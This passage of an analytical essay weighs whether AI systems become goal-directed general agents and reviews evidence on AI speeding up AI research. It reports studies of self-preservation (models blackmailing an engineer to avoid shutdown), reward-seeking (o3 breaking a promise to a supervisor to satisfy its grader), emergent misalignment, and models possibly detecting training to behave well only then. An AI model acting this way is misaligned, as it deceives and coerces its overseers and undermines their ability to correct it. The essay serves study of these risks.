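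Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object that a good predictor already steers, because it has to choose what to think about. Scientist AI has a component, the Explainer, that does something like this. It selects intermediate statements that might help with a question, much as a mathematician sketches a proof before filling in the steps. But training rewards these statements according to how well they help explain the fixed data, so the system can learn to direct its own reasoning without being rewarded for directing anything else. It is an open question whether it would learn to direct only its reasoning. Bengio and colleagues admit that a network might contain a hidden planner that its stated explanations don't reveal, though they expect this to be rare.

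The complete system has not been fully designed or built. The 2026 paper lists what the labelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The guarantee also covers only a single predictor, not several interacting ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

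LawZero has also published experiments on existing language models. In one study, researchers disturbed the internal activity of fairly small models during a particular sentence, then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. The models could often answer with perfect accuracy. Developers use some similar disturbances during training, so the researchers suggest that a model might be able to use them to detect that it is being trained. A model that could detect this might behave well only during training, which is one reason to want a training method that gives it no goals to hide.

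### From answers to actions

Even a perfect Scientist AI would be easy to turn into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues said in 2025. Someone could repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and tell it what happened. Turning Karnofsky's tool into an agent takes an even smaller change, replacing the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to carry it out.

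LawZero intends to do something like this, with safeguards. In the design that *AI Safety* (2026) describes, a separate program receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor estimates what could go wrong. This has the advantage that people can inspect and change the goal, because it is written in ordinary code rather than hidden inside a network. But the combination could still be a general agent if somebody gave it broad enough goals and enough ways to act, and an operator who found the safety checks inconvenient could remove them.

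A working Scientist AI would therefore refute the claim that superhuman intelligence must come with goals, though most superhuman systems might still have them. It would also change the argument for catastrophe, because the danger would come from a person connecting the predictor to a bad goal, or to a badly expressed good one, rather than from a goal that emerged unnoticed in training.

### Could a network be a general agent?

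All these designs raise the question of what happens when many such systems work together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, might first appear in a group of more limited agents with complementary skills. They called this "patchwork AGI". In a 2026 essay, James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas likewise expected the next intelligence explosion to look more like a growing society than a single enormous mind.

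Bostrom did not count corporations or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they are not intellects and do some things much worse than a single person, such as holding a real-time conversation. A network of AI systems could at least hold such a conversation, with one system talking to the user while thousands of others worked on the answer.

A general agent must be both able and disposed to act in many kinds of situation. A large enough network would clearly be able to, since a translator, a chemist, a lawyer and a programmer can together deal with situations that none of them could handle alone. But whether the network is disposed to act towards anything in particular doesn't follow from the dispositions of its members.

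Suppose three AI systems choose between plans A, B and C by majority vote. The first prefers A to B and B to C. The second prefers B to C and C to A, and the third prefers C to A and A to B. Each system's preferences are consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences are therefore circular, like those of the fruit buyer who paid for swaps. Drexler points out more generally that a system composed of rational agents need not maximise any utility function.

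Yet groups can have goals. Drexler himself expects organisations to pursue resources and self-preservation, and says that they would naturally use AI services to do so. A company that loses its main supplier finds another, and if its chief executive resigns, the board appoints a new one who goes on trying to make a profit. This suggests testing a network of AI systems by blocking one route to a result, or removing one of the members, and seeing whether the others find another way to the same result. A network that does this in many different kinds of situation is a general agent for the purposes of the argument for catastrophe, even if no single member is. A marketplace in which thousands of programs buy and sell translations would fail the test, because the programs are not working towards any overall result.

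Companies already run large teams of AI agents, and a team with a shared objective is more like the company than the marketplace. It may also be harder to stop than a single machine, because no single computer runs all of it. The Google DeepMind researchers proposed confining groups of agents to controlled markets with transaction records, reputations for participants and human oversight. Such controls would be useful even if the network had no goal. Trading programs, for example, can crash a market in minutes even though each is designed only to make money.

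## Experiments on whether AI models acquire broad and stable goals

Jebari and Lundborg's argument covers only what a machine can do to itself, so it leaves open whether training on a narrow job could give a machine much broader goals. Researchers can test this by fine-tuning an already trained language model (training it a little more on a small set of examples) and checking whether it behaves differently in situations unrelated to those examples. A general agent would also have to pursue its goals fairly consistently, and some experiments measure whether models do.

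### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as a class on computer security. The broad change therefore seems to have come from what the examples implied about the programmer's intentions, not from the flawed code alone.

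The effect is uneven, since the same fine-tuned model can answer one question badly and another well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere, but found no strong example. The original model's internal activity as it read each test question helped to predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning, so the pattern depends partly on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions on the training examples and the test questions. One would expect this if training had changed something the model uses in many situations, rather than adding a habit for one task.

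The models can't have derived a desire for AI to rule people from a desire to write bad code, because no chain of reasoning connects the two. Training changed them from outside, which Jebari and Lundborg allow, but the training examples did not spell out this change. Still, a model that makes hostile remarks may have no plan to act on them.

Training can also miss its target slightly. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on the teacher's outputs, even if these never mention the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examines how this happens with preferences for four similar colours: red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion. The early changes in the student were broad and similar whatever the teacher's trait, and more specific patterns came later. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the student's preferences for red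 and scarlet eventually increased more than its preference for vermilion, and this lasted until the end of training. MIRI fears a similar error with more important goals.

Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, in fields like health, science and education, to encourage traits like truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The resulting model did better than a comparison model, which had received the same amount of computing, on more than 80 percent of over 50 benchmarks, and the gains persisted when testers put the model under pressure. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

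### Learning what the grader wants

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader usually scores the model's work. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching what it does. The difference matters for the general-agent assumption because every training task has a grader. A desire for high scores could therefore direct behaviour in every task, which would make it productive in Jebari and Lundborg's sense.

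Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the model's grader rewards finishing tasks no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

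If the model follows its grader, the first copy should break the promise more often, and if it follows the company's leadership, the second copy should. If it follows neither, both copies should behave about the same. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model might not believe such odd claims in its instructions, or might realise it was being tested.

They tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed only to make it more capable and included no safety training. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

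| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 trials, so chance can't explain the change. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the 87 percent rate before it had read any documents, and it became honest when it believed that honesty would score well.

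Højmark and colleagues have some evidence that the late version was not simply better at absorbing documents. It comes from 14 coding tests in which the documents described trivial preferences, such as double quotation marks over single ones. During the run, the model sided more and more with the grader against other parties. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little. The size of the effect varied a lot from test to test, though.

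A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Changing the original model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the grader's favour. The shift was 86 points in a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. Training in one kind of cheating had apparently made the model care more about graders in general.

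Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seeking. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on a different model, Olmo 3, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The study was one person's course project, and it can't show which difference between the two training runs led to the different results.

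It is also unclear how general the disposition is. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a certain kind of situation. A model might think hard about graders during coding tasks that resemble its training, but just try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. So the o3 experiment is good evidence that training can produce a disposition that covers many tasks, but it is far from showing that a model has one goal for everything.

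### Why varied training could favour a general strategy

Researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have proposed a mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for how traits spread during reinforcement learning (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research, 2026). It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can use numbers to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. One such argument is that more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

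A simplified calculation shows how variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed at each kind of task either through a habit that works only on that kind of task or through a general strategy of working out what the grader wants. At the start, each habit is 1,000 times as strong as the general strategy. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and each step makes both the general strategy and the habit for that step's task 1 percent stronger.

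| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of the general strategy | General strategy against habit at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 21,000 times | about 21,000 times | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | about 145 times | about 21,000 times | 1 to 7 |
| 10 | about 2.7 times | about 21,000 times | 8 to 1 |

With ten kinds of task, each habit gets only 100 steps of practice, while the general strategy gets all 1,000. The general strategy therefore wins, even though it started far behind and is no better than the habits at any single task.

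This argument depends on the assumption that practice on one kind of task strengthens the general strategy on all the others. If reasoning about graders in programming did not encourage the same reasoning in medicine, a variety of tasks would give the general strategy no advantage. The experiments on spread and transfer come closest to measuring whether practice carries over in this way.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. In that model, reward-seeking can become dominant from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. The required diversity rises in a regular way as the starting probability falls.

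The same reasoning seems to apply to any goal that is useful everywhere, including a long-term goal of the model's own that it serves by earning reward for now. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* offers an argument, rather than a finding, that such a goal would do less well. The model has to keep checking whether earning reward is still the best way to reach its goal. If the answer during training is always yes, the check never affects the score, and it may gradually disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. If the argument is right, varied training is more likely to produce an agent that wants high scores than something like the paperclip maximiser, although such an agent could still have reasons to take over whatever produces the scores.

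Jebari and Lundborg hold that a derived desire is never more productive than its source. In the calculation, the general strategy was very weakly present from the start and training made it dominant, so it wasn't derived from any of the habits. A language model trained on text about tests, bosses and examiners has many such weak strategies that further training can strengthen, whereas AlphaZero was trained only on game boards.

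### Training that fixes the test and little else

Anthropic's experience in trying to correct a specific failure weighs against the evidence for spread. When researchers placed AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude, Anthropic's language model, not to do this. The table gives results for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

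| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good behaviour in very similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

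The second row is surprising because misbehaviour fell by only a third, even though all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an AI resisting a temptation much like the ones in the test. Examples in which the AI also discussed why it was resisting worked far better.

But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, which covered other kinds of situation. A company that relied on the test could therefore have thought it had solved a problem that it had mostly hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

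Training on the advice data did transfer to the test. In these examples a user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks it through with them, so they look much less like the test. They still worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger about dilemmas nearly identical to the test's, and the resulting model did best of those compared in the broader audit. The benefit depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training.

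The researchers think the original failure came mostly from what the model had learned by predicting text. Its safety training had consisted largely of ordinary conversations, so when it was given a scenario with incriminating emails and an impending shutdown, it continued the story as a science fiction writer might. Two other findings fit this explanation. The model misbehaved considerably more in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. And when the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

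If that is right, the desire to survive in these scenarios came from the characters in the text that the model had learned to imitate, much as the commenter on Ngo's reply had suggested in 2020. It did not come from a goal that engineers had given the model, or from the model's reasoning about one. How often the model misbehaved also depended partly on the character's name, which would be surprising if the model had a settled goal. Even after the new training, models answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what "you" think.

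So training can have broad or narrow effects, and the amount of training is a poor guide to which. The examples in the emergent misalignment and advice data show what sort of character is acting and why, while the near-copies mostly showed what to do. This difference may explain how broadly the training transferred, but that is only a plausible guess because the comparison is across different models and methods. Narrow transfer also has mixed implications for safety, since it limits both the harm from bad habits and the benefit from good ones.

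### Systematic and random errors

A model could have broad dispositions and still be too erratic to pursue anything for long. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is random. They use a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance is how much its results scatter around their own average.

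Suppose two heating systems are supposed to bring a room to 20 degrees. On four days, the first brings it to 23, 25, 23 and 25 degrees, and the second to 17, 25, 17 and 25. Each is off by 3 degrees on two days and by 5 on the other two, so both have an average squared error of 17. But the first system's average is 24 degrees, which gives a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 1, so it acts as if its target were a warmer room. The second system's average is 21, which gives a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 16, so it doesn't act as if it had any particular target temperature.

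Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 6 percent (1/17) for the first system and 94 percent (16/17) for the second. The dangerous machine in the argument for catastrophe resembles the first system, because it reliably pushes the world towards the wrong result.

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family the same questions at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. Hard questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much more random.

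The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks did better overall, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep aiming for it over many steps.

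This finding needs cautious interpretation because error-incoherence is a ratio, the share of error that comes from variance. For example, if an old heating system has a squared bias of 16 and a variance of 4, and a new one has 1 of each, total error has fallen from 20 to 2, but error-incoherence has risen from 20 to 50 percent. A more capable model can therefore score as more incoherent even when both its bias and its variance are lower.

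Random errors on these tasks could also reflect a lack of skill rather than the lack of a goal. Most of the tasks had a right answer, and a student who guesses at the hardest questions in an exam will make random errors but may still consistently want to pass. Perhaps the most relevant result is a smaller one, from open-ended questions about the model's own situation. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about disconnection, it responded differently nearly every time. This is hard to reconcile with a stable desire to keep running, at least in that model.

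Random errors are also easier to remove than bias. Averaging several attempts by o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of attempts but did not change the bias. If ten copies of the second heating system each chose a temperature independently and the thermostat used the average, the variance would fall from 16 to 1.6 and error-incoherence from 94 to about 62 percent. Hägele and colleagues point out that an AI acting in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again. But it could average or compare plans before acting on one, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help as well.

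Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI will often look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an important exception for bias caused by a training objective that differs from what the developers intended. As models improve, their random errors shrink and they get closer to the training objective, so a flaw in that objective could end up causing most of the remaining error. They believe their own tasks had no significant flaw of this kind. The o3 experiment deliberately set the grader's wishes against the developers', and the late version's behaviour was far from random.

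### From current models to much more capable ones

The trend towards randomness in long tasks may not continue. Models have been finishing longer and longer tasks despite any randomness that builds up along the way. The results for Qwen3 are also weak evidence about a superintelligence, since the largest model in that comparison was small enough for many universities to run.

Tests of behaviour have a different weakness, which is that they can miss rare failures. If a model did something disastrous in one decision out of 10,000, a test with 300 trials would find nothing 97 percent of the time, yet copies of the model that made a million decisions between them would do it about a hundred times. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has thought to test.

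More trials would help reveal rare behaviour, but not behaviour that depends on circumstances no laboratory can create. A reward-seeker behaves well because it expects a grader to approve. Højmark and colleagues point out that nothing ties its behaviour to its developers' intentions when there is no grader, or when the grader can't tell good work from work that only looks good. People can still check much of what current models do, but they would find it much harder to check the work of a machine that far exceeded them at nearly everything. The experiments can't show what a reward-seeker would do in that situation.

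Tarsney's theorems suggest that an agent is most tempted to seek power when it has a real chance of near-absolute power. No current model has such a chance, so researchers can only give models a story in which they do. The blackmail experiments show why this is a poor substitute, since a model may respond as it would to any other story, by writing what usually happens next.

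## Records of automated research and general-purpose agents in use

AI companies now use their models for real research, so there are records of this use as well as laboratory tests. The records are relevant first to the explosion premise, because they show how much of the work of improving AI is already done by AI. But the companies choose which figures to publish and how to define them.

### What the companies count

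Anthropic has published the most of these records. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. The last three rows of the table below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Figure | Value | What Anthropic counts |
|---|---|---|
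| Research and development that Claude leads | 1% in March 2026, 26% in August | Work in which Claude can do most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision |
| Code that Claude wrote | over 80% by May 2026 | Lines added to the production codebase that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Lines added per engineer per day |
| Output per researcher | about 4 times in March 2026 | Median estimate of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI |

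The first row uses a cut-off, which can make progress look sudden. Suppose Claude could do 45 percent of every task in March and 55 percent in August. If "most" means more than half, the figure would jump from 0 to 100 percent after a modest improvement. The rise actually recorded is good evidence that AI is taking over whole tasks, but it is a poor basis for projecting when AI will take over all of them.

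The figure also doesn't measure speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 percent of staff time and now took none, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work.

The share of code is a conservative estimate, since Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and ordinary programs generated some of the rest. But lines of code vary widely in value, and Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Presumably no one would have spent that long on it, so the fixes were useful but didn't save Anthropic four years of work.

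OpenAI has reported giving AI systems tasks that would take its staff days. In September 2026 it announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined work, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Calculating the overall gain would also require knowing how many tasks failed and how long staff spent checking the rest.

Whether any of this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Some companies use the term for any contribution AI makes to better models, while others use it only for AI that improves models autonomously. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that the first kind has gone on for years, with researchers using one generation of models to write code for the next.

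### Carrying out experiments and choosing them

Anthropic's tests suggest that AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research to do. In one test, Claude gets the code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. The average speed-up was about threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster.

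A team of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring method. The solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

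Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64 percent of cases, compared with 51 percent for the best model of November 2025. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 percent of the time.

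### How long a task AI can finish

The most widely used measure of progress comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. As Understanding AI explains, METR timed hired programmers on a set of tasks. It then estimates how much a model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

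GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. GPT-5 had one of about three hours in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in early 2026. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. METR had already increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31 in January 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Companies have since released stronger models. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier.

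A model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours still fails about half of tasks that long. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and the model has a 50 percent chance at each, it completes the project about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per task, it completes the project about a third of the time. METR therefore also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which is always much shorter.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering and have clear criteria for success. Researchers have no such criteria when they try to work out why a colleague's result looks odd or whether a project is still worth the money. The trend is strong evidence that AI can do longer pieces of well-specified work, but weaker evidence about how well it can do the parts of research that are hard to specify.

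### More code, but how much more progress?

Two studies of ordinary software companies show how a gain at one stage can shrink at the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes each developer proposed doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise. This is a real increase in how much code people can produce, although the order also gave developers some reason to split large changes into smaller ones to raise the count.

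The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Both numbers could be true if coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it is 36 percent of that work and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and decisions take as long as before. Releases would then come 1.3 times as fast, and even instant coding would make them only about 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic has met a similar obstacle, since its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it and have far more ideas than they can pursue.

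But AI research might depend on code more than an ordinary product does. In July, METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code implies about research speed. The answer depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work, such as choosing and interpreting experiments. If it substitutes poorly, researchers would spend most of the time they saved on that other work, so coding must have become at least 23 times faster to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they would put more of their time into code, and a smaller speed-up in coding would be enough.

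The table shows this for researchers who spent half their time coding before AI and have since divided their time as productively as possible. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

| σ | Speed-up in coding that gives 8 times the code | Resulting research output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

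On these assumptions, eight times as much code means a little under three times as much research per person, regardless of how well code can replace other work. The true figure is lower if AI writes more lines than a person would for the same job.

That is less than the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated, which fits other evidence that people overrate the help they get. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but they thought it increased the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. In a separate review that month, METR (2026) objected that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

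A randomised experiment would be better than a survey, but it has become hard to run. METR's 2025 experiment found that AI slowed down experienced open-source programmers. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* explains that when METR tried again, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the people who would probably have shown the largest gains were missing. Some who did take part ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could tell how long each task had taken.

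Researchers also need chips for experiments, so even an accurate figure for their output would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers about five times faster would be enough. The two estimates of the required productivity gain differ by a factor of about eight.

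### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring progress itself is one way round this problem. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far on whether AI progress is speeding up.

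METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

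Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If that guess is right, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, rather than 1.9 times, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.6. But METR considered the 80 percent figure very uncertain and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

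The pace of AI progress can double without a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when companies started to train models to reason at length before answering. AI wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code then, so automated research can hardly have caused that acceleration. A new training technique can speed up progress once, after which the pace holds steady. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising because of what AI contributes, and a single year of faster progress can't establish that.

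Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the following year. Readers can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

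An earlier episode shows why such access matters. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible but more reassuring than the private figures.

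### Two readings of the same facts

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data might not settle the matter. It describes a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Some participants expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while others expected slower progress that levels off with humans still ahead in important areas. All agreed that companies were already using AI in their research.

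The disagreement came from different pictures of how automation proceeds:

- *Explosion.* AI does a growing share of the work, and research speeds up by 20 percent, then tenfold, then a hundredfold. Faster progress soon removes any remaining bottleneck.
- *Fizzle.* AI also takes over more and more of the work, but each advance yields too little to drive the next, and capabilities level off.
- *Amdahl's law.* Some jobs resist automation and set the overall pace, as with the software releases. The name comes from a rule about speeding up computers.
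- *Expanding pie.* As AI takes over old jobs, researchers find that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be fast, but people remain central.

People who expect fast AI progress and people who expect slow progress can each explain away evidence for the other view. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress could treat this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools that engineers would soon fix. AI successes can also be read both ways. If models have automated most coding, the rest of research may follow, or coding may have come first because it is unusually easy to specify and check.

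Anthropic's records from 2026 contain some evidence for nearly every view. METR's estimate of the pace fits the explosion picture, the queue for code review fits Amdahl's law, and engineers who now mostly direct and check AI fit the expanding pie. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is evidence about the next year, but Toner and colleagues point out that a bottleneck nobody has observed may not have started to matter yet.

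Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks as a ladder that runs from engineering to conducting experiments, proposing them, and finally setting strategy. They suggest watching how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next. On Anthropic's evidence, AI has largely mastered engineering, conducts experiments well when somebody specifies them, and has started to propose them. Shrinking intervals between rungs would support the explosion picture, while the expanding pie picture would gain support if researchers keep moving into new tasks that AI can't do.

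They also suggest tracking how far companies' internal models are ahead of the ones on sale, and how much computing power companies devote to experiments designed by AI, which would show how much managers trust its judgement. The drawback of the ladder is that evidence about the top rung may arrive only shortly before AI can do everything.

Participants at the workshop also disagreed about whether AI that could automate AI research would be good at anything else. It might need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before it could run a factory or develop a drug. For now, companies automate their research with general models that they also sell for other work. The separate research services Drexler described could have produced an intelligence explosion without a general agent, but the systems speeding up research at Anthropic are general-purpose agents.

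### How companies came to sell agents

AI companies now build and sell general-purpose agents. They developed these agents in a few years by making small changes to a product that only wrote text.

In 2023 a programmer who wanted help would ask a chatbot for a few lines of code, copy them into a file, run the program, and paste any error message back into the chat. The person carried out every action, as with Karnofsky's tool that only displays its recommendation. An agent automates this exchange. A surrounding program gives the language model a goal and a list of actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model writes an action, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's text. This repeats until the model writes that the job is finished. The loop isn't specific to programming, and the same model can book a trip if its actions are instead those of a web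 browser and an email account.

Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and other products followed, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. That year Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate software engineering, said in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks autonomously. On one set of research problems, AI models beat people for the first two hours and then fell behind. By 2026 Anthropic's agents were running their own code and delegating hours of work to other agents.

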